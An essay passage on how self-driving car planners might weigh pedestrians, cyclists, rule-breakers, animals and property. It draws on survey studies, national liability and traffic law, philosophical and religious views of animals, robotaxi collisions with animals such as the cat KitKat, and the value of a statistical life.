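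Drivers outside Japan also ignore pedestrians' right of way. *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China* reviews earlier research in which many drivers failed to yield at marked crossings, especially when few people were crossing. Yielding more often to larger groups resembles the preference for saving the larger number, although a driver may stop for a crowd only because it is harder to drive through.

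Driving systems trained on recordings can learn these habits. A network trained on recordings of Niigata's drivers from 2023 could have learned to drive past three out of four people waiting at a crossing, even though this is illegal and many of those same drivers might have condemned it in a survey.

### Who brought the danger

A pedestrian who breaks the law usually endangers herself most, whereas a car endangers everyone around it. The German transport ministry's ethics commission based a rule for automated vehicles on this difference. It says that people who do not create the risk of traffic, such as pedestrians, must not be sacrificed to save those who do, such as the car's passengers, who benefit from the journey even if they aren't driving.

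Public support for putting pedestrians first varies. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan, mainly about whether owners should be able to choose their car's ethics settings. The three main options were to always save pedestrians, always save the car's occupants, or always save the larger number. Participants could also let the car choose at random between occupants and pedestrians.

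Asked which setting all cars should have, 55.3% of the British participants chose saving the most people, while 54.6% of the Japanese participants chose saving pedestrians. The rule chosen by the Japanese majority would have a car kill several passengers to save one pedestrian. That fits the Moral Machine data, in which Japan had the weakest preference for saving more lives.

Takaguchi and colleagues also asked which setting people would want in a car they were buying. They then asked twice more, telling participants to imagine first a young family member who would often be a passenger, then one who would often be a pedestrian.

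| Setting chosen for one's own car | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save occupants, no family mentioned | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Save occupants, young relative often a passenger | 57% | 40.2% |
| Save pedestrians, no family mentioned | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Save pedestrians, young relative often a pedestrian | 50% | 74.3% |

In these samples, support for saving pedestrians was 33.5 percentage points higher in Japan than in the UK when no family was mentioned. Adding one sentence about a young relative in the car raised British support for saving the occupants by almost exactly the same amount.

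In a further test, participants chose between cars with different settings and prices. From their choices, the team estimated that British buyers would need a discount of about £10,700 to accept a car that put pedestrians first instead of one that saved the most people, while Japanese buyers would pay about £4,180 extra for it. The purchases were hypothetical, and participants in both countries were volunteers from online work platforms. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that the Japanese preference may come from communitarian values, recent publicity about elderly drivers hitting pedestrians, or lower car ownership. If car ownership is the explanation, the two groups may share the same values, but Japanese participants may be more likely to picture themselves as pedestrians.

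Other experiments give some support to that possibility. In the study by Frank and colleagues, participants who imagined themselves as the passenger or the pedestrian leaned more towards protecting that person. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) examined the effect more thoroughly in Germany in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*. They randomly assigned participants the role of pedestrian, passenger or observer, then showed them sketches of a car that had to hit either the people on the road or an obstacle that would kill everyone inside, and gave them 15 seconds to answer.

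The scenarios in the first two experiments, which had 325 and 365 participants, involved one passenger and one to ten pedestrians. Participants in the role of pedestrian were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those in the role of passenger were the least willing. Support for sacrificing the passenger rose with the number of pedestrians in all three roles. In the second experiment, most participants in the passenger role were willing to die to save two or more people.

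The next two experiments, with 312 and 388 participants, tested the German commission's principle by setting the life of one pedestrian against those of up to ten passengers. Applied strictly, the principle would protect the pedestrian however many passengers were at risk. Most participants did protect the pedestrian when there was one life on each side, except those in the passenger role in the last experiment. But as the number of passengers grew, participants became more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian. They treated not having created the danger as a reason to protect someone, but one that enough lives could outweigh.

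Mayer and colleagues worried that people had offered to sacrifice themselves only to look good. In a fifth experiment, they used indirect questioning, which hides each person's answer but still allows an estimate for the group. They found no sign that a wish to look good had produced the earlier results, though participants risked nothing by choosing self-sacrifice in a hypothetical situation.

A cyclist is vulnerable next to a car but can endanger pedestrians on a pavement. Jiji Press' *Japan Logs Record-High Pedestrian-Cyclist Accidents in 2025* (2026) reports 3,269 accidents between pedestrians and cyclists that year, about 57% of them on pavements or crossings. The planner would therefore have to work out who created the danger in each encounter, rather than assign that label to a type of road user.

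### Vulnerability and who pays after a crash

The cost function already accounts for part of a vulnerable person's claim to protection. The harm formula used by Geisslinger and colleagues treats people who are not enclosed in a vehicle separately, because the same collision hurts them more. Raising a cyclist's *w* for the same reason would count that fragility twice. A child's tendency to run into the road belongs in *p*, the probability of a collision, rather than in *w*.

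A separate argument for giving pedestrians and cyclists more weight is that people who can do the most harm owe the most care. Britain's Highway Code has included this principle since 2022 as the "hierarchy of road users", and Dutch liability law applies it to who pays for damage after a crash.

Under Article 185 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, the owner of a motor vehicle is liable for injuries to a pedestrian or cyclist unless the owner can prove force majeure, which roughly means that the driver did nothing wrong and could not reasonably have allowed for what the other person did. Dutch courts rarely accept this defence. If it fails, an injured person aged 14 or over receives at least half of the damages, even if the accident was mostly their own fault, and a child under 14 receives full damages. These rules do not apply if the injured person acted intentionally or with recklessness close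 to intent.

Suppose an adult cyclist rides through a red light and a driver who is going slightly too fast hits him. His losses are €100,000, and a court considers him 80% to blame. Under the Dutch rule he still gets at least €50,000, and a twelve-year-old would get the full €100,000. An English court would reduce the adult's damages by his share of the blame, leaving €20,000. Because English law is based on fault, he would get nothing if the driver had not been negligent. In the few American states that keep the traditional rule of contributory negligence, he would normally get nothing even from a negligent driver, because he was partly at fault himself.

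The Dutch rule determines who pays, usually an insurer, and does not make the driver guilty of an offence, but it could still affect how software behaves. nuTonomy's priority order ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause. If engineers defined "fault" as legal liability, the same code would usually place hitting the cyclist who ran the red light under the higher rule in the Netherlands, but under the lower one in England whenever the car had been driving carefully.

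### How drivers see cyclists

Nobody in this debate defends disliking someone as a reason for protecting them less, but such dislike may affect how people drive, and therefore the recordings that a driving system learns from.

In *Dehumanization of cyclists predicts self-reported aggressive behaviour toward them*, Delbosc, Naznin and colleagues (2019) applied a measure that psychologists normally use to study prejudice against ethnic and religious groups. Their 442 participants came from three Australian states, according to Monash University's *Face off*. Half saw the familiar picture of an ape evolving into a human, and the others saw a version that began with a cockroach, which the team designed because people often insult cyclists by comparing them to insects. Participants moved a slider to show how "evolved" they considered the average cyclist.

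Of those who had not cycled in the past year, 55% rated cyclists as less than fully human, as did 30% of the cyclists. These percentages sound worse than they are, because a rating of 99 out of 100 counts the same as a 20. The average rating was 82, according to MinnPost's *Do drivers consider cyclists to be fully human?* (2019). The results would be easier to interpret if the same people had also rated the average motorist. The sample was younger, richer and more male than the Australian population, and Delbosc and colleagues call the work a pilot study.

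More worryingly, 17% of non-cyclists said they had deliberately used a car to block a cyclist, and 11% said they had deliberately driven close to one. Among people who cycled, the figures were 8% and 5%. Participants who rated cyclists as less human reported more aggression, but it is unclear which came first, since a driver who has argued with a cyclist may think less of cyclists afterwards.

One proposed explanation is that drivers rarely see a cyclist's face. Limb and Collyer tested a version of this idea on 563 people, as they describe in The Conversation's *Safety vests and helmets make cyclists look less human*. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of people holding bicycles and chose the person who looked "less human". Limb and Collyer expected helmets to make people look less human by hiding their hair and eyes. Helmets did have this effect, but high-visibility vests had an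 even stronger one, according to Flinders University's *Safety gear may make cyclists seem 'less human'* (2023). Vests don't hide hair or eyes, so this result doesn't fit the explanation very well.

The test also shares a weakness with the Moral Machine, because participants had to choose someone from each pair even if they thought both people looked perfectly human. And clothing doesn't seem to have much effect on what drivers say they do. In *Why Not Pedal for the Planet?*, 425 participants saw a picture of a cyclist in either lycra or casual clothes, and the two groups reported similar levels of aggression.

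There is better evidence that drivers respond to faces. Escape Collective reports that when Delbosc's team later studied road-safety posters, drivers had more positive attitudes to a cyclist shown from the front than to one shown from behind. Something similar may happen with pedestrians. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles* cites research in which drivers approached a crossing faster, and braked less gradually, when the pedestrian had not made eye contact. A self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers might learn to give less room to people who are looking away, even though it doesn't need eye contact.

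All this may be different where almost everyone cycles. In large bicycle-friendly cities in the Netherlands, Denmark and Germany, bicycles account for between 10% and 37% of commuting trips, according to *Bike Share Usage and the Built Environment*. People of all kinds ride to work, school and the shops. A driver there probably cycles too, and the cyclist ahead may well be a colleague or a neighbour's child.

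The Australian results can't establish that mass cycling makes drivers kinder. Delbosc and colleagues recommend further research on dehumanisation in places where cyclists are a minority. Even some of the Australian cyclists did not rate cyclists as fully human, so being a cyclist doesn't guarantee a high opinion of cyclists. The number of cyclists is also a crude way to sort countries. *Cycling provision separated from motor traffic* groups India and China with the Netherlands and Denmark as countries with medium or high levels of cycling, and puts Australia, Britain and the United States in the low group. Yet drivers may not show the same consideration to a Dutch office worker and an Indian labourer who both cycle to work.

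The Australian figures suggest a risk in using human driving as training data. If some drivers deliberately pass too close, a system that copies average human driving will learn to leave a smaller gap than careful drivers do. Its passing distance would then partly reflect a prejudice its engineers didn't intend.

### Whether the law follows values or forms them

Dutch liability law seems to reflect how much the Dutch value cyclists, and the timing partly supports this. The Dutch were cycling in large numbers long before their Supreme Court developed the half-compensation and full-compensation rules in the early 1990s, so those rules can't have created mass cycling. They may have helped to maintain the attitudes that came with it.

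American jaywalking laws, and the campaigns for them, helped to form the values that now seem to justify those laws. In the early twentieth century, people on foot used the whole street. The historian Peter Norton has described how motoring groups campaigned in the 1910s and 1920s for restrictions on walking and encouraged the public to ridicule "jaywalkers". Many Americans later came to see it as obvious that streets belong mainly to cars and that a pedestrian who gets hit outside a crossing is to blame.

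The law alone had little effect at Japan's crossings. Drivers were already required to stop in 2019, when more than four in five cars drove past the Federation's staff. A designer can use the law to find out what a car must do, and stopping rates to predict what pedestrians will expect, but neither reliably measures how much people think a pedestrian's life should count.

### Whether a rule-breaker has accepted the risk

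The usual argument for giving rule-breakers less protection is that they knew the danger and chose it. The danger is real. Pelé and colleagues cite Australian research in which crossing on red carried about eight times the collision risk of crossing on green. The argument also has some public support. Just over half of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred to spare people who obeyed the law, even when given the option to ignore personal features.

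The argument that people accept the risks they take fails for young children, because a six-year-old who runs after a ball has not weighed the risk. Legal systems recognise this but draw the line at different ages. Dutch law gives full compensation up to 14, while the fines that Japan introduced for cyclists in April 2026 start at 16, according to Kyodo News' *自転車青切符どちらが多い？* (2026) ("Which bicycle tickets are more common?"). A car that applied either age limit would have to estimate ages from camera images, and a tall twelve-year-old could lose her protection because of her height.

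It also fails where there is no safe way to cross nearby. If a main road separates a village from its school and the nearest crossing is a kilometre away, the people who walk across have no reasonable alternative. The road authority created the risk by not building a crossing, and giving these pedestrians a lower weight would reduce their protection further. Japanese law is more sensible, because it also requires drivers to give way to pedestrians at junctions without marked crossings.

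That leaves the competent adult who ignores a red light at a perfectly good crossing. She has accepted some risk, including the risk that a driver will not see her in time, but she has not agreed that a driver who does see her may brake less hard. Similarly, a mountaineer who accepts the risk of an avalanche does not give anyone permission to start one. Where crossing on red is an offence, the usual penalty is a modest fine, and it would be odd to program a car in a way that adds a higher chance of death.

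A practical objection is that people will step into the road whenever they like if they know every car will stop. This could seriously inconvenience passengers and other traffic, and sudden braking can injure people. But cars that brake less for rule-breakers would deter them only by occasionally hitting one. Fines, barriers and better-placed crossings are less brutal ways to keep people from stepping into traffic.

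Rule-breaking still matters when saving the person who broke the rule would mean endangering someone who did not. Suppose a car can avoid a woman crossing on red only by swerving onto the pavement, where a man is waiting for the green light. He can reasonably object to being hit because of her decision. But his objection does not justify hitting her when the alternative is a delay, a hard stop or a dented parked car. A lower *w* for rule-breakers would make harm to her count for less in all of these cases. A priority order can avoid this if lawfulness counts only when two people face the same harm and the car cannot protect both.

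## Animals on the road: religion, ownership and the capacity to suffer

A dog that runs into the road has not accepted a risk or chosen to break a rule, so the arguments about fault that divide people over pedestrians don't apply to it. People still disagree about how much the dog should count, partly because they have different reasons for counting it at all. One reason is that it can suffer. Another is religious, since some traditions hold certain animals sacred and others restrict the killing of any animal. The dog may also have an owner, who would lose a companion or a working animal, or it may matter to a community, like a stray that a whole street feeds.

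These reasons favour different animals. An injured stray suffers as much as an injured pet, but no owner loses anything. A cow wandering through an Indian town may be sacred to most of the people who pass her. The main reason to spare a hedgehog is that it can suffer. Applying these reasons also requires different information. A camera can show whether an animal is a dog or a cow, but it can't reliably show whether a dog has an owner, and it can't show that people on the street feed it.

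### Whether suffering is what counts

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the classic utilitarian view of animals in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The question, he wrote, is "not, Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?" In the same footnote he accepted killing animals for food, because he thought they do not dread death in advance and are no worse off for being dead. On that view, a car that kills a deer instantly does far less harm than one that leaves it alive with a broken spine.

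Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that similar interests deserve equal weight whatever the species, so a dog's pain counts as much as the same amount of pain in a person. He thinks it is worse to kill a being that has plans for its future, so he does not conclude that their lives are equally valuable. Other utilitarians object that even a painless death harms a dog if it would have gone on to enjoy its life. A utilitarian planner would therefore need separate numbers for an animal's pain and its death. What the car does after a collision would also matter, since an injured animal may suffer for hours if nobody calls for help.

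Immanuel Kant thought that people have no duties to animals themselves. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, published in 1797, he condemned cruelty to animals because it dulls the sympathy that people need in dealing with each other. This argument is hard to apply to a car because a car has no sympathy. A follower of Kant would have to consider the effect on the sympathy of the people involved, such as engineers who program a car to give no weight to a dog's life or passengers who get used to riding in cars that run over animals.

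Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, rejects that conclusion in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She argues that when people treat their own good as worth pursuing, they value themselves as beings for whom things can go well or badly. Animals are also such beings, so consistency requires people to treat them as ends in themselves. On her view, the dog has a claim of its own, regardless of how hitting it affects anyone's character.

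### Hindu, Buddhist and Islamic positions

Hindu texts value *ahimsa*, or not injuring living things, highly but disagree about how strict it is. In the *Laws of Manu*, an ancient Sanskrit code, some verses allow meat from sacrifices, while others in the same chapter warn that nobody can obtain meat without hurting a living creature. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, the wise regard a learned Brahmin, a cow, an elephant and a dog equally, which is hard to reconcile with ranking the cow above the dog. The historian D. N. Jha has argued that Indians in the Vedic period sacrificed and ate cattle, and that the cow's present status developed later. India's constitution directs the states to move towards banning cow slaughter, and most restrict it to some degree, but Kerala allows it.

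Reverence for cows does not imply that a car should hit a person to save a cow. Mohandas Gandhi, who considered protecting cows central to Hinduism, wrote in *Hind Swaraj* in 1909 that killing a Muslim to save a cow would make him an enemy of both.

The first Buddhist precept, to refrain from killing living beings, covers both animals and people, but not equally. Under the Theravada monastic code, a monk who deliberately kills a human being permanently loses his place in the order, while one who deliberately kills an animal has to confess it. The fifth-century commentator Buddhaghosa held that killing a large animal is worse than killing a small one because it takes more effort. Buddhists disagree about what the precept requires of people who don't do the killing themselves. Theravada texts let monks eat meat if they have no reason to think someone killed the animal for them, but the *Lankavatara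 Sutra*, a major Mahayana text, condemns eating meat altogether.

Intention is central to Buddhist ethics. In one traditional story, a blind monk treads on insects as he walks up and down. When other monks complain, the Buddha replies that the man could not see the insects and did not mean to kill them. By the same reasoning, a driver who hits a dog she never saw has not broken the precept against killing. But an engineer who gives dogs a weight of zero knows that a large fleet will hit some of them, and Buddhists could reasonably dispute whether her foresight amounts to an intention to kill.

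The Quran (6:38) describes animals and birds as communities like those of human beings. In well-known reports about the Prophet Muhammad, God forgave one woman for giving water to a thirsty dog and punished another for shutting up a cat until it died. Most of the main schools of Sunni law hold that at least a dog's saliva is ritually impure, while the Maliki school considers the living animal pure. Impurity concerns washing and prayer, and does not permit anyone to hurt a dog. Scholars disagree about how far the Quran places humans above other creatures. Sarra Tlili argued in *Animals in the Qur'an* (2012) that the usual human-centred reading comes more from the commentators than from the text.

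The thirteenth-century jurist al-Nawawi discussed a case that closely resembles the choice between a person, a dog and a parked car. A crew must lighten a ship that is in danger of sinking. They may not throw animals overboard if discarding lifeless cargo would be enough. If it isn't, they may sacrifice the animals to save the people. This is a priority order in the sense used for planners, with human life first, animals second and property last.

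Gandhi, the monastic code and al-Nawawi all put a human life above an animal's, as most respondents to the Moral Machine did. The three traditions are more likely to disagree with a carmaker, and with each other, about what people should give up for an animal when no human life is at stake, such as whether to brake hard for a cow or accept a dented door to save a dog. Scripture is an imperfect guide to what believers think, so finding out what people in these places value requires surveys.

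### How far the moral circle extends

Psychologists use the term "moral circle" for the beings and things to which a person feels moral obligations. They often measure it by asking people to place relatives, strangers, animals, plants and others in concentric rings, from those that deserve the most concern to those that deserve none.

Early studies, mostly in English-speaking countries, found that people typically showed the most moral concern for family and friends, followed by members of their own group, outsiders such as foreigners, the environment, and finally criminals. *Exploring cultural and individual differences in the hierarchy of moral concern* tested this order with data from 6,665 people in 41 cultural groups. On average, 11 of its 13 rankings held. Countries culturally closer to the United States, where the first study took place, matched the order more closely.

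Cultures and individuals differed most in their concern for non-human animals and the environment. People ranked family and friends above other members of their own group in more countries than they ranked human outsiders above the environment. A carmaker could therefore expect more disagreement about the cow than about which people matter most, although a ranking of how much people care does not show how much risk they would accept to save it.

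Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, studied people who put nature above human outsiders. They used surveys of 7,443 students in 42 countries and nationally representative samples totalling 640,178 people in 86 countries. At least 25% of participants valued nature more than humans, and about 35% valued humans more. Putting nature first was more common in countries with higher human development and better environmental performance. Participants who put nature first showed slightly more bias against outsiders, but the team found no consistent evidence that people value nature at the expense of valuing humans.

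The national characteristics that Law and colleagues examined explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in people's answers. Most of the disagreement may therefore be between people in the same country. If so, giving each country its own animal weight would still be wrong for a large part of every country's population. But "nature" in these surveys covers much more than a dog in the road, and someone who cares deeply about coral reefs may not be especially fond of dogs.

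Moral circles also vary with social conditions. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2022) compared 36 countries and found smaller circles where people trusted each other less, saw society as breaking down or perceived more economic inequality. Actual income inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, made no difference. These correlations can't establish that distrust shrinks the circle. If it does, a country's low concern for animals may partly reflect hard times rather than a settled moral belief, and it could change within a few years.

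People may also disagree about how to treat animals because they disagree about what animals can feel or think. According to a widely cited hypothesis, people grant a being moral standing to the extent that they believe it has these capacities. *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* (2026) examines that link in six diverse cultures. If the link is the same everywhere, two societies could treat dogs differently only because one of them underestimates what dogs feel. Evidence about animal minds could settle that factual disagreement, which would not support descriptive relativism. How people use animals can also affect what they believe about animal minds. In earlier experiments by psychologist Brock Bastian and others, people attributed less of a mind to animals they expected to eat.

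### What a driver must do after hitting an animal

Collision laws show more concretely which reasons governments have acted on. In Great Britain, section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires a driver who injures certain animals to stop and give her details to anyone with good reason to ask. If she doesn't give them, she must report the accident to the police within 24 hours. New York's law also requires drivers to help the animal get attention. German law treats an injured pet or farm animal as damage to its owner, so a driver who leaves without giving her details can be guilty of leaving the scene of an accident.

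| Animal hit | Great Britain | New York State | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Stop and give details, or report to police | Stop, look for the owner or an officer, and get help for the animal | Stop and give details to the owner or police |
| Cat | No specific duty | Same as for a dog | Same as for a dog |
| Livestock | Same as for a dog | Same as for a dog, for horses and cattle | Same as for a dog |
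| Wildlife | No specific duty | No duty under the same law | Report deer, wild boar and other large game in most states |

The British list consists of horses, cattle, donkeys, mules, sheep, pigs, goats and dogs. A driver who hits a goat has to stop, while one who hits a cat can legally drive on. Cats presumably suffer as much as goats, and many owners love them more. The British government's explanation for leaving cats out is that the listed animals are working animals. In New York the fine is higher for hitting a guide dog at work, which reflects how much a disabled person depends on it.

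Sweden has a longer list for wildlife. Drivers there must mark the place and call the police after hitting a moose, deer, wild boar, bear, wolf, wolverine, lynx, otter, mouflon or eagle, even if the animal runs away. A hunter can then track down an injured animal and end its suffering, but the list also serves to protect game and rare species. It omits hares, foxes and badgers, although they can suffer too.

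Religious respect for animals does not always lead to strict traffic law. In 2022 the Bombay High Court threw out a case against a food-delivery rider in Mumbai who had hit and killed a stray dog. The police had charged him with rash driving and causing hurt after a woman who fed local strays complained. The judges accepted that people may treat a dog as a member of the family, but held that these offences protect only human beings. Indian law does punish people who deliberately kill or maim animals, but the rider had not killed the dog deliberately.

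These duties apply only after a crash, and they mostly serve owners or wildlife management. A robotaxi company could comply with all of them even if its cars never braked for cats.

### When the danger is to the people in the car

Advice to drivers about animals is often based more on the danger to people in the car than on what the animals are worth. A moose weighs several hundred kilograms and has long legs, so the front of a car hits the legs and the body comes through the windscreen. The same can happen with cattle and camels. Maine's transport department tells drivers to brake and, if they can't avoid a crash, to aim for the moose's tail end and duck. American agencies usually tell drivers facing a deer to brake firmly and stay in their lane, because swerving can cause a head-on collision or a crash into a tree.

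A planner can reproduce most of this advice without giving any animal a weight. In an invented example where a human death counts as 1, hitting a moose carries an expected harm of 0.2 to the people in the car, and hitting a cat carries none. Swerving is certain to spare either animal but carries an expected harm of 0.01 from a crash with something else. If all animals have a weight of zero, the planner swerves for the moose, because 0.2 is more than 0.01, and drives over the cat, because 0 is less than 0.01. It would swerve for the cat only if a cat's death counted for more than a hundredth of a human death.

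The way a car treats moose is therefore almost no evidence of how much its makers care about animals. The way it treats a cat on an empty road is better evidence, because braking does very little harm if nobody is behind, so giving the cat's life even a tiny weight should make the car slow down.

German courts have applied similar reasoning to human drivers. The traffic code forbids braking hard without a compelling reason when another vehicle is behind, and courts have often ruled that a small animal is not a compelling reason. In 1996 the Federal Court of Justice rejected an insurance claim by a driver who had swerved to avoid a hare. The court did not consider the hare's life, and held that the risk of swerving was out of proportion to the little damage the hare was likely to do to the car.

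### The death of KitKat

On 27 October 2025, shortly before midnight, a Waymo robotaxi ran over a tabby cat called KitKat outside Randa's Market in San Francisco's Mission District. The shop's owner had taken him in six years earlier to catch mice, and neighbours knew him as the "Mayor of 16th Street". Within days they built a memorial of candles, flowers and cat food.

Three days later Waymo confirmed that its car had killed KitKat. The company said that while the car was picking up passengers, the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". But two witnesses told Mission Local (2025) that KitKat sat in front of the car for about seven seconds before walking underneath it.

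Footage from the shop's camera, released that December, supported the witnesses' accounts. According to Mission Local, KitKat was under the car near its front right tyre for about 25 seconds. A woman crouched there and tried to get him out. Within seconds of her stepping back, the car drove off and ran over the rear half of his body. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) identifies her as Meg Brigman, who said she had wondered whether to hit one of the cameras or scream. She thinks a human driver would have stopped to ask what was wrong.

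Waymo's spokeswoman told the newspaper that the car's video matched the shop's. She said the company had left the woman out of its first statement because it did not want to suggest that she was to blame. This does not explain why the company said the cat darted under a moving car when it had been sitting by the wheel. Waymo filed a crash report with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, that matches the time and city of KitKat's death. It describes a cat sitting partly under the car's front right corner while a pedestrian reaches for it.

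Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025) reports that Jackie Fielder, who represents the Mission on the city's Board of Supervisors, responded on 4 November with a resolution asking the state to let counties vote on whether to allow driverless cars. California regulates these cars at state level, and a 2024 bill to give cities more control had already failed. KQED (2025) quotes Fielder accusing Waymo's owner of treating "our animals as data points". The Teamsters union, whose members could lose driving jobs to automation, supported her. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University and advises the state, told Mission Local that county-by-county bans would be a "bureaucratic nightmare", though she thought counties should be able to request exemptions for particular areas.

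KitKat's place in the neighbourhood accounts for most of this attention. Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat* points out that in the preceding weeks the city had collected the bodies of twelve other cats hit by cars, and none of them got a shrine or a resolution. The grief of people who knew him was a real harm, but no planner could have given him extra weight for it. The car could not tell him from the other twelve, so protecting a cat like him requires protecting every cat.

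### A duck in Austin and an argument about kittens

In spring 2026 a car from another company, Avride, killed a mother duck near her nest beside a lake in Austin, Texas. In *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*, Landymore (2026) quotes a resident who said the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all" and had just driven through a stop sign, with a person in the driver's seat. Avride said, citing its data, that the car had stopped properly at every sign, and temporarily kept its cars off the roads around the lake. Park users knew this duck too, and one described her as wildlife "that we all know and love".

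By October 2026 pets had become part of the competition between robotaxi companies. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced that the company's Austin service would run until 11 pm instead of 10 pm, and said the main obstacle to night driving was avoiding "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*, doubts this explanation. The sun set in Austin just after 7 pm at that time of year, so it was no darker at 11 than at 10. Tesla relies on cameras, whereas Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers and doesn't depend on visual contrast between a kitten and the road.

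Musk then called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" and promoted a Tesla software update for detecting animals at night (Price, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*, 2026). He gave no data on how well the update worked. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Waymo reported at least nine crashes involving animals, six of them domestic (Ghanamma, *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’*, 2026). Tesla reported one, involving a robotaxi with a human supervisor. But Tesla's fleet was much smaller and operated mostly in one city, so these totals do not show which company's cars hit more animals per mile.

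### Failing to detect an animal and giving it little weight

The evidence about KitKat's death fits a failure of perception better than it fits indifference to animals at Waymo, which his mourners tended to blame. Cummings told Mission Local that the car almost certainly detected him while he was in front of it. Once he was underneath, no sensor could detect him, and she said the system lacks object permanence, the understanding that something hidden from view still exists. The probability of hitting him in the car's cost function would then have dropped to about zero. Multiplying that probability by a larger weight would have made almost no difference, so a car programmed to weight cats as heavily as children would have driven off in the same way.

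A similar failure injured a person in 2023, when a robotaxi from Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, failed to detect a woman pinned underneath it and dragged her 20 feet. The accident does not suggest that Cruise gave little weight to human safety.

A company's concern for animals can still affect what its cars detect, because the company chooses which sensors to buy and how cautiously the car pulls away. Changing Lanes explains that the obvious remedies have drawbacks. Cameras under a car get dirty and break, and a car that scanned its surroundings for 15 seconds and then crept off at 5 km/h would block bicycle lanes and delay buses. A company that accepts a blind spot under its cars to avoid these problems has chosen how much protection to give whatever might be there. When KitKat's owner asked for sensors underneath the cars, he pointed out that this could include small children.

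In several other collisions, the car evidently did detect the animal. In June 2026, Waymo reported that a dog came out from between two parked cars in San Francisco, and that the robotaxi slowed and moved left but still hit it at 16 mph (NHTSA, 2026). Other reports describe cars slowing for a domestic animal in Los Angeles and a raccoon in Texas. These cars gave the animals some weight, or at least treated them as obstacles to avoid, but could not avoid them in time.

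Other collision reports are harder to interpret. Waymo mentions no braking before impact in its reports on a collision with a domestic animal in San Francisco in November 2025, at 20 mph, and one with a deer in Burlingame, at 48 mph. The software may have detected the animal too late, or it may have detected it in time and calculated that braking would be worse. According to Futurism, a passenger first wrote after the San Francisco collision that an average driver would have slammed on the brakes, then admitted to being unsure whether a human would have avoided the dog.

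The companies hold most of the data that could settle such cases. When a Waymo car killed a small dog in 2023, the company said that the system had "correctly identified the dog" but could not avoid it, according to InsideEVs' *‘Folks on the Sidewalk Started Yelling’*. Waymo then reconstructed the crash in a simulation, compared its car with a model of a constantly attentive human driver, and concluded that the collision was unavoidable (Fortune, 2023). The comparison is sensible, but Waymo designed it and ran it on its own records.

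To show that a car gave an animal too little weight, an investigator would need evidence that the system recognised the animal in time, could have braked or steered safely, and did neither. None of the public accounts of KitKat, the duck or the dogs contains all of that. For the smallest animals, though, Margines described a deliberate policy to Berk. Under that policy, which covers chipmunks and birds, a Waymo car may recognise a squirrel and still run it over.

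## Property damage and the price put on harm

Almost everyone ranks human life above things. Al-Nawawi's crew throws the cargo overboard before the animals, and few people today would change the order. India's Supreme Court takes the same view. In the motor insurance judgment *National Insurance Co. Ltd. Versus Smt. Thungala Dhana Laxmi & Ors*, Karol (2026) repeats the court's earlier statement that "no pecuniary or administrative constraint can outweigh the sanctity of human life".

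Every road system accepts some deaths in return for faster travel and lower spending. A limit of 20 km/h on every road would prevent a great many deaths, but no country has one, because people want to get to work and receive their deliveries. Governments also turn down safety works that cost too much. In 2002 a British minister told Parliament that his department valued each prevented death at £1.14 million when it assessed road schemes, alongside criteria such as the environment (Hansard (2002)). At that value, a new £3 million junction that would prevent one death could not have been justified on safety alone.

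People who would never sacrifice an identifiable person's life to save a car still accept small risks to people in exchange for money and time. A planner's decisions mostly involve small risks. If it gave people strict priority over property, it would wreck a row of parked cars to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of bruising somebody. A cost function that includes property avoids this, but it needs an exchange rate between injuries and repair bills.

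### What a statistical life is

Governments already publish such a rate. The value of a statistical life is the amount a society is taken to pay for a reduction in risk that prevents one expected death. Suppose a crash barrier would cut the risk of dying by 1 in 100,000 for each of a town's 100,000 residents, and each of them would pay $50 for it. Together they would pay $5 million, and on average one fewer person would die:

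$$\text{VSL}=\frac{\$50}{1/100{,}000}=\$5{,}000{,}000$$

None of these people has agreed to die for $5 million. The figure applies only to small risks. Someone who pays $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would not necessarily pay $2.5 million to remove a one in two risk. She probably doesn't have that much, and if she did, she might pay everything she had. The figure is therefore much better suited to deciding how much room to leave beside a cyclist than to deciding whether to make a swerve that will probably kill him.

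*The value of a statistical life in the context of road safety* (Wijnen, Dahdah and Pkhikidze, 2025) describes two ways to estimate what people would pay for a lower risk of death. Researchers can ask them in a survey or observe how they choose between more and less risk. An older method values a life by the person's productive capacity, often using income. It leaves out the enjoyment of being alive and gives much lower values.

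The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. New Zealand's transport agency adopted NZ$12.5 million in 2021 prices, about US$8.8 million at the time. Australia's federal government has used A$5.7 million in 2024 prices, about US$3.8 million. India's transport minister put the cost of a road death at about 9.1 million rupees, then roughly $125,000, according to Business Today's *Road accident in India more 'dangerous than COVID-19 pandemic'* (2021). His figure is a cost estimate and may not measure quite the same thing as the others.

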